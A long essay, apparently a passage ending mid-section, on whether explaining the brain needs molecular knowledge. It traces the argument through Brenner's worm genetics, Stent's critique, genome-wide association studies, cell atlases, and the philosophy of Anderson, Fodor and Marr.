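# Does understanding the brain require understanding the genome and proteome first?

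## The question, and the parts of the brain it concerns

Humans and most other animals use the brain to perceive, remember, decide and move. Its neurons send one another electrical and chemical signals using proteins, which they build from instructions in their DNA. Since the 1960s, when biologists began to trace behaviour back to single genes, scientists have disagreed about how much molecular detail an explanation of the brain needs. Some hold that nobody can understand the brain before understanding its genes and proteins. Others hold that computations, circuits or cells explain thought, and that the explanation can leave out most of the molecular detail. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "understanding" can mean several things, and partly because the claim that molecular knowledge is necessary has stronger and weaker versions.

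### From a gene to a movement

Reaching for a cup depends on a long chain of parts that starts with the genome, which is all of an organism's DNA. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, the paired chemical units that make up the DNA sequence. A gene is a stretch of DNA, and a protein-coding gene specifies the order of the amino acids in a protein. In gene expression, a cell copies the gene into messenger RNA, a shorter-lived molecule, and ribosomes then build the protein by joining amino acids in the order the RNA specifies.

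Almost every cell in a body has the same genome. Cells differ because they express different genes, in different amounts, depending on their surroundings and their past. As a result, the proteome (all the proteins in a cell or tissue, with their amounts and chemical states) varies from cell to cell and hour to hour, while the genome stays much the same.

The most important proteins for signalling are ion channels and receptors. An ion channel is a pore in the cell membrane that lets ions (charged atoms) through. A receptor reacts when a particular chemical binds to it, and some receptors are channels that the chemical opens. At rest, the inside of a neuron has a negative voltage relative to the outside. Positive ions flowing in raise the voltage. Once it passes a threshold, the neuron fires, meaning that more channels open rapidly and a pulse travels down its output fibre, the axon.

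The axon ends at synapses, where one neuron passes a chemical signal to another, typically across a gap of 20 to 40 nanometres. The arriving pulse opens calcium channels, calcium flows in, and small packets release transmitter into the gap, where it binds to receptors on the far side. The strength of the synapse's effect on the next neuron depends heavily on those receptors, and more receptors of the same type let in more current. One synapse seldom makes a neuron fire. The neuron adds up many inputs, some raising its voltage and some lowering it, and fires when the total passes the threshold. Most of this knowledge comes from cell cultures and laboratory animals, and knowledge of human synapses is still limited, according to the review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*.

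When you reach for a cup, some of this adding-up happens in the basal ganglia, a group of linked regions deep in the brain that adjust commands for movement. *A Review of the Recent Advances in the Pharmacological Management of Parkinson's Disease* describes two routes through them, a direct pathway that promotes movement and an indirect pathway that restrains it. Neurons in a region called the substantia nigra supply both with dopamine, a neuromodulator. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons and synapses respond to their other inputs, often at a distance from where they are released. Dopamine excites the direct pathway, whose neurons carry the D1 receptor, and inhibits the indirect pathway, whose neurons carry the D2 receptor. Both effects favour movement. In Parkinson's disease the dopamine neurons of the substantia nigra die, and patients develop slowness, rigidity and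 a tremor at rest.

Genes affect how a neuron fires, and firing in turn alters which genes the neuron expresses. A connectome leaves out the chemistry and records only which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses.

### How many genes, neurons and synapses

Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Estimates in the 1980s ranged from 50,000 to 100,000, as *The status of the human gene catalogue* recounts, and fell to between 30,000 and 40,000 when the genome was first published. The exact number is still uncertain. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, merged the three main reference lists and found 21,871 genes classified as protein-coding in at least one list, but only 19,268 in all three. They suspect that as many as 3,000 of the listed genes should not be classified as protein-coding. One gene can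 also produce several forms of a protein, so the number of genes does not give the number of proteins.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. That figure comes from four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71, which the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues analysed in 2009. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the mathematician Alain Goriely reconstructed the four counts, which range from about 79 to 95 billion, and examined how precisely they estimate the average for people in general. With only four brains, the 95% confidence interval for that average is 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. The method also identifies neurons by a marker protein that some types of neuron do not make, so it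 can miss them.

Synapse counts are rougher still. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collects published estimates that include 100 trillion for the whole brain and 150 trillion for the neocortex, its folded outer sheet, which cannot both be right because the neocortex is only part of the brain. Estimates of the average per neuron range from 1,000 to about 30,000. The evidence probably supports only an order of magnitude, 10<sup>14</sup>, or about five billion synapses for every protein-coding gene. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, the first animal whose connectome biologists completed, has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, but nobody has mapped a whole human brain in that detail.

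### What "understanding the brain" can mean

In *What does it mean to understand the brain?*, Cashin-Garbutt (2022) put the title question to nine neuroscientists, whose answers ranged from explaining the brain's flexibility to easing the burden of addiction. Kording, Blohm and colleagues (2020), in *Appreciating the variety of goals in computational neuroscience*, listed twelve goals that a brain model can have and asked 113 authors to rate 251 of their own papers against them. On average, they rated interpretability as the most important goal and clinical relevance as the least. The sample was small and far from random, but the ratings varied widely, and Kording and colleagues argue that many disputes about a model's merit are really disputes about its goal. Four goals matter most here: predicting the brain's activity, explaining how it achieves some capacity, building something that does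 the same, and repairing it.

Prediction is the easiest to score, because researchers can show an animal a new image and compare the activity a model predicts with the activity they record. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) discuss a model of the mouse visual cortex that predicts responses to new types of stimulus and in new animals. They do not think it explains vision, and they compare it to Ptolemy's epicycles, which gave accurate positions for the planets from a false theory of the heavens. They also cite networks trained on orbits simulated with Newton's laws, which predicted orbits with high accuracy but failed at related physics problems. Prediction is still useful for theory. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), which describes a contest to predict human brain responses to films, points out that researchers can use predictive success to decide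 between rival explanations and to find which properties of a model make it work.

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, borrow a test from the physicist Richard Feynman: someone understands a theory if they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. They would be reluctant to say we understood a circuit if we could predict its behaviour only by running a detailed simulation. Zahid Padamsey, one of Cashin-Garbutt's nine, says that a supercomputer simulating every atom of the brain might predict it perfectly, but "we wouldn't understand anything", because the model would have too many parameters (numbers that somebody must measure, fit or guess before a model will run).

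Research on face recognition shows what an explanation of a brain capacity can look like. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed three macaque monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects while recording from cells that respond mainly to faces. They represented each image as a point in a space of visual features and found the direction in that space along which each cell's firing increased. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, each cell had the same preferred direction for faces as for other objects, which suits the task of detecting a face. The code then changed within about 20 milliseconds. In one of the two face areas, 62% of the cells clearly reversed their tuning along the main dimensions, and the population began to respond to finer features that distinguish one face from another.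 The switch came later in the second area, so Shi and colleagues attribute the earlier switch to connections within the first area rather than feedback from the second. This explains step by step how a capacity works, without referring to molecules. Researchers disagree about whether such an account is complete, and the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation became the usual way to argue that it can be.

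*How Brains Are Built* (Granger, 2017) takes Feynman's famous motto, "If I cannot build it, I do not understand it," as the standard for computational neuroscience. But a machine can match one of the brain's abilities while working differently. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) studied a network that recognises faces very well and found units in it that were selective for particular people. Learning how closely the network resembled the brain still required comparing those units with recordings from monkey and human neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a stated level of detail. Its example is a language model that has learned from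 someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style convincingly, but it will probably invent an answer to a question about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

Repair can succeed with very little of the rest, and the standard example is lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania, though he had been led to it by a theory about uric acid that Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, describes as completely false. The lithium label of the FDA, the American drug regulator, reports an eight-week trial in 81 patients aged 7 to 17, in which scores on a mania scale fell by 12.9 points on lithium and 7.3 on placebo. The label lists the mechanism by which lithium stabilises mood as "unknown".

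Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, review lithium's effects on two enzymes in particular, as well as on growth factors, transmitters, the immune system and biological rhythms, and conclude that its therapeutic mechanism is still not fully clear. Belmaker is more sceptical, because many of the biochemical findings have failed to replicate and other drugs with no known mechanism in common with lithium also steady patients' moods. In BALANCE, a large trial that compared lithium with the drug valproate, 41% of patients on lithium stayed free of episodes against 31% on valproate, but the investigators found no clinical features that predicted the outcome. So psychiatrists can treat the disorder to some extent without being able to explain the treatment or predict whom it will help, and certainly without being able to build anything that has moods. Levodopa,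 the main drug for Parkinson's disease, is better understood. *The Effect of Dopaminergic Therapies in Parkinson's Disease on Non-Motor Symptoms* traces its benefit to a known step, its conversion into the missing dopamine inside the brain.

### Three claims about genes and proteins

The *derivation claim* is that someone who had the genome could work out from it how the brain works. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued along these lines in 2010, and the biologist PZ Myers rejected the argument in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. The *prerequisite claim* is that nobody can understand the brain without first understanding its genes and proteins. The *measurement claim* is that researchers must measure some molecular quantities to predict what a given circuit does.

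The derivation claim is that the genome is sufficient for understanding the brain. The prerequisite claim is that any real understanding of the brain requires molecular knowledge first. The measurement claim, which is much weaker, is that making predictions about a particular circuit requires measuring some quantities.

The measurement claim can be true even if the prerequisite claim is false. Suppose a physiologist has a complete wiring diagram of the two pathways through the basal ganglia and wants to predict the effect of a burst of dopamine. Dopamine excites neurons that carry D1 receptors and inhibits neurons that carry D2 receptors, so the physiologist also needs to know which neurons carry which receptor and, for a numerical prediction, how many. These are molecular quantities, so the measurement claim holds for this circuit. Once the physiologist has them, though, they can serve as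 parameters in a model that explains how the circuit releases one movement and holds back another. That explanation doesn't require the DNA sequence of the receptor's gene, the way the protein folds, or any account of the thousands of other proteins in the cell.

The example is simplified and makes only a logical point. Understanding a real circuit may require a handful of such measurements or an unmanageable number, and it may be possible to infer some quantities from others that are easier to observe. Zanichelli and colleagues hold that receptors and ion channels determine the strength of synapses and the excitability of neurons, and that accurate models need this information. They consider it unresolved which other details matter. The candidates include gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), particular proteins, neuromodulators, and the glial cells surrounding neurons.

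## From 1963: tracing behaviour back to genes and proteins

In June 1963 the biologist Sydney Brenner wrote to Max Perutz, head of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, that molecular biologists had solved nearly all the "classical" problems of their field or would within a decade. Brenner, who had helped identify messenger RNA, now wanted to work on development and the nervous system. He thought both subjects were stuck because nobody could break them into steps. *Unraveling the mechanisms of synapse formation and axon regeneration* quotes his complaint about "our inability to define unitary steps of any given process". Geneticists had found such steps in bacteria and viruses by damaging one gene at a time and seeing where a process stopped. Brenner proposed to "tame a small metazoan organism" (a many-celled animal) and do the same with it.

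The Medical Research Council, which funded the laboratory, resisted the project at first because its officers thought it was not really molecular biology. The historian Soraya de Chadarevian reports in *Of Worms and Programmes* (1998) that James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, would not have given Brenner "a penny" for it. Brenner tested about sixty species of nematode, some from his own backyard, before he settled on *C. elegans*. The worm is a millimetre long, eats bacteria and completes its life cycle in about three days. It is small enough for an electron microscopist to map all 302 of its neurons.

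Ankeny (2001) places the choice in a period when biologists were calling the brain their "last remaining frontier" and several molecular biologists were turning to it at the same time. Seymour Benzer chose the fruit fly. In *From the Gene to Behavior*, he wrote that molecular genetics "inevitably does away with itself" as the gap between genetics and biochemistry closes, so he and others had turned to the nervous system and behaviour. Brenner admired Benzer's work but thought the fly's nervous system, with about 100,000 neurons, was much too large to map completely.

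### Worms that move wrongly

In *The Genetics of Caenorhabditis elegans* (1974), Brenner described making mutants by soaking young adult worms for four hours in a chemical that damages DNA, then letting them breed. Most of the resulting mutations were recessive, so a worm showed the fault only if both its copies of the gene were damaged. In most animals, a geneticist has to arrange matings to bring two damaged copies together. But a *C. elegans* hermaphrodite makes both eggs and sperm and fertilises itself, so a quarter of the offspring of a worm with one damaged copy will have two. Faults therefore appeared among the grandchildren of the treated worms, where Brenner spotted them by eye.

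A normal worm lies on its side and slides along in smooth waves, bending towards its back and then its belly. If someone taps the plate in front of it, it reverses. Brenner labelled any worm whose movement was detectably faulty "uncoordinated", or *unc*, and the faults ranged from slight errors to paralysis. Even a badly paralysed worm could usually live and breed in the laboratory, because its throat still pumped, it was surrounded by food and it needed no mate. When a worm could not lay its eggs, the young hatched inside it and ate it.

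Brenner crossed pairs of mutants to find out whether their faults were in the same gene. If the offspring moved normally, each parent had supplied a working copy of the gene that was faulty in the other, so the faults were in different genes. He characterised about 300 mutants and assigned them to about 100 genes, 77 of which affected movement. The same genes came up repeatedly. All 21 twitching mutants, for example, had faults in a single gene, *unc-22*. Brenner inferred that he had found nearly all the genes whose loss produces an obvious and distinctive fault, though certainly not all the genes that specify the nervous system.

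The gene *unc-5* is the clearest case of Brenner's plan carried out in full, from gene to protein to nervous system to behaviour. Brenner found that several independent *unc-5* mutants lacked the dorsal nerve cord, a bundle of nerve fibres along the worm's back. Many of the neurons that drive the muscles have their cell bodies on the belly side and must send fibres around the body to reach the back. Later researchers found that *unc-5* codes for a receptor that steers these growing fibres away from a protein released on the belly side. Without the receptor, many fibres never reach the back, the muscles there do not receive their normal signals, and the worm cannot make a proper wave.

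The work on *unc-5* also shows the limits of the plan. It explains how a nerve cord comes to be in the right place, but not how a worm with a normal nerve cord produces a rhythm of bends that travels along its body. Explaining that requires studying the circuit. Brenner knew this from the start. He divided the problem into how genes specify a nervous system and how a nervous system produces behaviour, and he argued that both required a way to analyse the structure in between.

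Brenner also expected some mutants to have normal wiring that worked badly. He could not yet identify any in 1974, though one of his own experiments had probably already produced some. The poison lannate normally paralyses and then kills worms by blocking the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine, the transmitter that makes their muscles contract. Brenner bred seven independent mutants that survived it, all with faults in the gene *unc-17*. They were severely uncoordinated on an ordinary plate but moved better on one containing lannate. Later researchers found that *unc-17* codes for the protein that loads acetylcholine into the packets that neurons release. The mutants release too little acetylcholine, so lannate helps them by making it last longer. Knowing what the protein does therefore explains something about how an adult nervous system works that a wiring diagram alone would not have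 revealed.

### Stent's objection

Brenner hoped for more than a list of such cases because he expected development to follow a "genetic programme" with a logical structure, an idea he and other molecular biologists had borrowed from computing. De Chadarevian reports that he "disappeared into a computer for about 18 months" before he began the worm work in earnest, and that he distinguished the software of organisms from their hardware. The first mutants encouraged him because a mutation often changed one group of neurons but not the others, as if the programme had separate subroutines. If such a programme existed and biologists could read it, something close to the derivation claim would be true, at least for how a nervous system is built.

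Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley who had also moved into neurobiology, thought that this rested on a confusion. He made the argument in 1980, in the 1981 review *Strength and Weakness of the Genetic Approach* and again in 1985. According to de Chadarevian, its main points, and often its wording, stayed the same. Stent held that a programme corresponds part by part to what it produces. The order of the bases in a gene corresponds in this way to the order of the amino acids in a protein, so the gene is a programme for the amino acid chain. But even the folding of that chain depends partly on its surroundings, and Stent knew of no plausible way the steps of an animal's development could match the structure of its genome.

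Stent compared the development of a nervous system to the colonisation of an island. Plants and animals arrive in a fairly predictable order and form a familiar kind of community, but none of the species carries a plan for that community in its genes. The order comes from a long series of partly random interactions among the colonists and with the island. If a mutation disturbs development, that shows the gene is one of the causes, but not that it is part of a set of instructions.

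I think Stent's definition of a programme is too strict if computers are the model, because a few lines of code can print a million digits without corresponding to them part by part.

His point about mutations still holds without the definition, though, and research on the worm soon supported it. In 1983 John Sulston and colleagues published the complete cell lineage of *C. elegans*, every division from the fertilised egg onwards. The pattern was almost the same in every worm, and nobody could find a logic in it. Brenner conceded in 1984 that there was hardly a shorter rule for development than "just describing what there is". He still believed that genes must ultimately explain the organism, but he had given up the programme and now regarded cells as the units of development. Ankeny views the early descriptive work on the worm more favourably, arguing that it made the later experiments and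 explanations possible.

De Chadarevian notes that Stent attacked the "ideological" side of the genetic approach, the belief that genes control the structure and function of the nervous system, but praised its "instrumental" side, in which researchers use mutants to study how development works. In *The strengths of the genetic approach to understanding neural systems development*, the neurobiologist Anthony-Samuel LaMantia reads Stent less charitably, as doubting that genetics was much use at all. LaMantia responds with the work of his own teacher, Ray Guillery.

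Guillery studied albino animals. In mammals, some nerve fibres from each eye cross to the other side of the brain and some stay on their own side, and in albinos too many cross. Fur farmers had bred mink in a range of coat colours, which gave Guillery a graded series of mutations. The less pigment a mink had, the fewer fibres stayed on their own side. The layers of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay station between eye and cortex, and its connections to the cortex changed in proportion. Guillery, LaMantia and others then removed eyes from ferrets before birth. With both eyes gone, the relay still formed in the right place and at a reasonable size, but without proper layers. With one eye gone, the relay's two sides developed differently, according to how many fibres still reached each.

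Guillery and his colleagues learned from this that incoming fibres shape the relay they connect to. They used the mutation as a precise experimental tool, without cloning a gene, and discovered a rule about how cells affect one another. This is the kind of result Stent had asked developmental neurobiologists to look for. LaMantia and Stent therefore disagree less than LaMantia suggests.

Stent's own research went further and left genes out. Stent (1998), in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, describes how his laboratory worked out the way a leech swims. The leech flattens its body and sends a wave along it from head to tail as its back and belly muscles contract in turn. William Kristan and Carol Ort helped him identify the neurons that drive these muscles, and found that each fires about 20 degrees of the cycle ahead of its counterpart in the next segment. Kristan then showed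 that a nerve cord removed from the body could keep up the rhythm without sensory signals. With Otto Friesen, the group traced the rhythm to a network of neurons that inhibit one another in a ring, so that the activity never settles.

That explains a behaviour at the level of cells and connections without any knowledge of the leech's genome, which counts against the claim that the genome must be understood first, at least for simple rhythmic movements. Even so, the leech has almost vanished from laboratories. LaMantia says this is because researchers cannot easily manipulate its genes.

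### From worms to people

Brenner did not think the worm programme justified quick conclusions about human minds. In the 1994 interview *Relating genes to function*, he recalls the arguments of the early 1960s over whether genes specify intelligence, which he found baffling. Genes obviously affect intelligence in the sense that nobody can build a brain without them. To say more, he thought, someone would first have to find "the machine inside the organism that generates intelligence", then ask how genes affect it. On this view the molecular explanation comes second, which is the reverse of the claim that understanding the brain requires understanding the genome and proteome first.

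The worm was not much use for studying intelligence. *The beginning of connectomics* reports that when Robert Horvitz, later a leading worm biologist, suggested studying learning and memory, Brenner replied that he did not think worms learned or remembered anything. *Wormholes* (1998) credits worm genetics with advances that may help to explain human neurobiology, but sees "severe limitations" in using the worm to explain any significant human behaviour.

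The best-known human counterpart to Brenner's mutants is a British family that researchers call KE. About half its members, over three generations, have a severe speech disorder, which geneticists traced in 2001 to a change in a single DNA letter in the gene *FOXP2*. Affected members struggle to make the quick, precise sequences of mouth movements that speech requires, and many also have trouble with grammar and with understanding sentences. Because the disorder follows the mutation so exactly through the family, journalists soon wrote about a "gene for language".

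*FOXP2* codes for a protein that switches other genes on and off, in the lungs as well as the brain. Mice have a very similar gene, and so do songbirds, which learn their songs poorly when researchers reduce its activity in one part of the brain. Most people with language disorders have normal copies of it. The discovery showed that speech needs this protein to develop normally, and it gave researchers a way to study the circuits the protein affects. It did not explain how people form sentences, or why mice can't. Mutations in *unc-5* cause a missing nerve cord that a microscopist can see, but *FOXP2* acts through hundreds of other genes on brain circuits that nobody has worked out.

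Most differences between people do not come from single genes of this kind. To find the smaller influences, geneticists run genome-wide association studies, which test millions of common DNA variants, one at a time, for a link with some trait. In 2022 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium compared about 77,000 people with schizophrenia to 244,000 without it and found 287 regions of the genome where common variants differed in frequency between the two groups. A score that added up the effects of many variants typically explained about 7% of the variation in people's liability to the disorder.

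Another consortium published a study of about three million people in the same year and found 3,952 variants linked to how long people stay in education. Its genetic score explained 12 to 16% of the variation in schooling. Controlling for the parents' scores, which isolates the effect of the variants a child happens to inherit, roughly halved the link between score and schooling. Much of the difference probably reflects the homes that parents provide, differences between populations, and people's tendency to marry others like themselves.

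The calculation behind these scores shows why they predict without explaining. For each person, the researchers compute

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

where x is the number of copies the person carries of a given variant (0, 1 or 2) and β is the size of that variant's statistical association with the trait. Nothing in the sum depends on how a variant has its effect. Neighbouring variants usually pass from parent to child together, so the one in the sum may only sit near the one that matters. Most of them lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, and presumably change how much of some protein some cells make at some stage of life. The route from there may also run through society. In 1972 the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that kept red-haired children out of school, where genes for red hair would predict poor reading.

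Even a complete and correct list of causes would leave thousands of small effects to add up, with nothing comparable to the missing nerve cord. The schizophrenia study did provide a useful clue, because its associations were concentrated in genes expressed in neurons but not in those expressed in other tissues. To follow that up, researchers need to know which cells use which genes.

### Catalogues of cells and synapses

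In 2023 scientists at the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle published an atlas of cell types for the whole mouse brain. They measured the RNA in about four million single cells, sorted the cells into more than 5,000 types by which genes they expressed, and mapped the types in thin slices of brain. Combinations of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, were enough to tell the types apart across the brain.

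Brenner (2010), in *Sequences and consequences*, explains why proteins are harder to catalogue than RNA. Any stretch of DNA or RNA binds to its complementary sequence, so a chemist who knows the sequence can make a probe for it. No such rule exists for proteins, so researchers have to find an antibody or some other binding molecule for each one by trial. Seth Grant's group in Edinburgh instead altered mice so that two proteins found in excitatory synapses would glow. In 2018 they reported on about a billion synapses, which they sorted into types by protein content, size and shape. Each region of the brain had its own mixture of types.

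These catalogues are useful for the measurement claim. Someone modelling the basal ganglia can look up which neurons express the D1 receptor and which express the D2. But RNA levels are only a rough guide to the amount of protein, and a catalogue of types alone is not enough to tell what any of them does. The atlas is closer to a parts list than to Stent's group's explanation of how the leech swims.

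### Brenner's verdict in 2010

By 2010 Brenner was impatient with what he called "low input, high throughput, no output" biology. In *Sequences and consequences* he mainly criticised systems biology, particularly the hope that if researchers measured enough molecules under enough conditions, a computer program would reveal how cells function. He argued that this was an inverse problem, an attempt to recover the workings of a system from its behaviour, and that such problems can be solved only under special conditions.

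Brenner took his example from X-ray crystallography. A crystallographer fires X-rays at a crystal and measures the strength of the reflections to work out how its atoms are arranged. But the strength of a reflection is the square of its amplitude, and a number and its negative have the same square, so the measurement loses some of the information, called the phase. With n reflections there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible combinations of phases, too many to try when n is in the hundreds or thousands. Crystallographers can measure the phase in some other way, or they can bring in outside knowledge, as Watson and Crick did with DNA. Once they have guessed a structure, they can easily solve the forward problem by calculating the pattern it would produce and comparing it with the real one. Brenner wanted biologists to work forwards too, from the components and their interactions to the behaviour.

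Brenner's crystallography example supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. Crystallographers do find structures, because they collect the extra information. Biologists can also collect extra information by intervening in a system and watching what changes, as Brenner did with his mutants. His argument is strongest against collecting ever more observations of an undisturbed system with no theory to guide the choice of model.

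Brenner was just as firm that nobody could ignore molecules. Organisms pass on a description of themselves, written in DNA, and molecules interpret it, so "the molecular explanation must constitute the core" of any understanding of living things. When a Buddhist priest told him that many Buddhists think mountains are alive, Brenner disagreed because a mountain can't be cloned.

But he did not think that biologists should start from the genome. Many complicated processes lie between the sequence and the animal, and biologists will have to know them in considerable detail before they can understand a genome. That makes the genome "too cryptic" a level for organising data or deriving theories. This view, from a man who had spent decades on genes and behaviour, goes against the derivation claim. It also reverses the usual order, since biologists would have to understand cells to understand the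 genome.

He wrote that the "correct level of abstraction is the cell" and called his approach "middle-out" because a biologist can look down from the cell to the molecules and up to the organism. He thought this would make the detail manageable. A mammalian cell has about 20,000 active genes, but the protein chains they specify mostly work in assemblies. If an assembly has ten members on average, the cell has about 2,000 molecular devices. The cell's interior is also divided into compartments, each with about 200 devices.

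Once biologists know what a device does, Brenner added, they can "submerge the details of its structure" and keep only the relation between its input and output. To predict how a drug will affect the heart, they would need to know the chain of devices between the receptor and the contracting muscle, what each one does and how many a cell contains. That is a lot to learn, but it consists of functions and quantities, which is what the measurement claim requires. Brenner says molecules are the core of biology, but his method lets researchers drop most molecular detail once they have summarised it.

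If a set of transcription factors defines a type of cell, and the type predicts what the cell will do, biologists can work out a great deal from a short description. But neurons change with experience, and Brenner asked whether a neuron that has learned something is still the same type of cell as its untrained neighbour. He left this question open, and it matters more for the brain than for the heart.

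## From 1972: the argument that cognition is explained at higher levels

When Brenner settled on the cell in 2010, physicists, philosophers and vision scientists had been arguing for almost forty years about the general question behind his choice, which is how far knowing a system's parts and the laws they obey explains how it works. Neuroscientists who leave out most molecular detail still cite three writers from the start of that argument, Philip Anderson, Jerry Fodor and David Marr, who favored higher-level explanations for quite different reasons.

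### Anderson: knowing the laws is not enough

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972), a physicist at Bell Laboratories who studied solids, assumed that minds and bodies obey the same fundamental laws as everything else, which he called the reductionist hypothesis. He rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis that people often assume comes with it, that someone who knew the fundamental laws could rebuild the universe from them.

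He began with ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of physics are the same for the pyramid and its upside-down twin, and the molecule flips between the two as the nitrogen atom passes through the base about 30 billion times a second. Averaged over time, the molecule is therefore as symmetrical as the laws. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it flip at all. The sugars that living things make, which have about 40 atoms each, all twist the same way and never flip. The same laws govern all these molecules, but a chemist who describes sugar has to ignore flipping and use a new concept, handedness.

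Larger systems can be much harder to predict. Some metals conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, and physicists took 30 years to explain this superconductivity after they had all the fundamental laws they needed. Anderson expected the same difficulty at each step from physics through chemistry and cell biology to psychology. He complained about molecular biologists who wanted to reduce everything about people to chemistry, "from the common cold and all mental disease to the religious instinct". He wrote that there are surely more levels of organisation between DNA and human behaviour than between DNA and quantum electrodynamics.

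Superconductivity is good evidence against the derivation claim, because physicists who knew the laws still could not work out the consequences. It doesn't count against the prerequisite claim, because nobody could have explained superconductivity without quantum mechanics. Crystals are better evidence against that claim. Anderson remarks that scientists could already deduce the regularity of crystals in the mid-19th century, decades before anyone knew what atoms consist of. Whether explaining a phenomenon requires understanding the level below first seems to vary, and physics alone can't settle whether explaining thought does.

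Anderson doubted that the simple cases in physics had any useful parallel in biology, except that building a system up from its parts is nearly impossible, while explaining it in terms of them is often fruitful. His example of such an explanation was the reduction of genetics to biochemistry.

### Fodor: kinds that no physicist would recognise

Fodor, a philosopher at MIT, attacked a view that many philosophers of science then held, that every true theory in psychology, economics or biology must eventually reduce to physics. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, first spelled out what such a reduction would take. Suppose psychologists have a law that states of kind S₁ bring about states of kind S₂. To reduce it, someone must find physical kinds P₁ and P₂ such that

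S₁ ⇌ P₁, S₂ ⇌ P₂, and P₁ → P₂.

The last formula is an ordinary physical law. The other two are "bridge laws", which match each psychological kind with one physical kind. Fodor thought such laws probably don't exist.

Fodor argued from Gresham's law in economics, which says that bad money drives out good. When two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signing a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", and it would have to include every currency that anyone could ever invent. Fodor said it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if such a list matched a category that physicists use.

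Fodor suspected that psychology is in the same position. Brains may reach the same psychological end by many different neural means, and a machine without neurons might share some of a person's psychology. Multiple realisation is the name for the same function being carried out by physically different systems. Hilary Putnam had made the case for it in the 1960s. Fodor's argument is compatible with the view that every particular thought is a physical event in a brain. He believed that many physiologists had confused this view with the much stronger one that every *kind* of thought matches a kind of brain event.

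The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that Fodor could not claim both that a mental kind has physically different forms and that scientific laws apply to it. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A geologist who tests a thousand pieces of jadeite learns nothing about nephrite, so there is no science of jade as such. Kim argued that if memory in people, octopuses and machines has nothing physical in common, there is no reason to expect a law that psychologists confirm in people to hold for the others. Fodor's 1997 reply ended with the question "why is there anything except physics?", and he admitted that he did not know the answer. Loewer (2009) takes that question as its title and starting point. Natural selection and learning offer at least a partial answer for brains. Both keep whatever works, so they can push different tissues towards the same function, which nothing does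 for minerals.

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, argued that even if a psychological kind has many physical forms, a physicist could in principle explain each occurrence of it. The psychological explanation covers more cases and the physical one gives more detail about each, and which is better depends on what someone wants to know. If Sober is right, multiple realisation justifies stopping above the molecular level, but it doesn't make a molecular explanation wrong.

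William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale doubted the evidence that brains vary so much. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), they pointed out that neuroscientists routinely study the visual areas of macaques to learn about people, which would be hopeless if different species did the same thing in unrelated ways. Shi and colleagues' research on face cells in three macaques depends on the same assumption. Bechtel and Mundale thought that philosophers had been describing mental states loosely and brains in detail. For example, someone who says that a person and an octopus can both be hungry may define hunger as whatever makes an animal look for food, but describe the two brains closely enough to notice every difference. If they described hunger just as closely, the octopus's would turn out to be unlike ours as well, and if they described brains as loosely as hunger, two human brains would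 look much the same.

This is a strong reply to Fodor's guess about nervous systems, but a weaker one to his point about possible machines. It also gives little support to the claim that we must understand the genome and proteome first. A mechanism that monkeys and people share may well be a pattern of connections, which a physiologist can describe without knowing whether the two species have the same proteins.

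Fodor also accepted that the laws of psychology have exceptions, and he expected the explanations to come from a lower level. When tired or drugged people don't do what a psychological law predicts, the psychologist leaves the explanation to the physiologist. But a doctor or modeller who has to predict what one particular brain will do has to account for the exceptions too, and this is where the measurement claim applies.

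### Marr: three levels of explanation

Marr began as a theorist of neurons. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. It proposed that each of the cerebellum's 15 million Purkinje cells can learn more than 200 patterns. In *Vision*, published in 1982, two years after his death, he explains that the theory disappointed him because, even if it was correct, it didn't show how to program a mechanical arm. He felt the same about research on single cells in the visual system. Finding a cell that responds to hands would prove that such a cell existed, but would not explain how to build one or why it would be useful to an animal.

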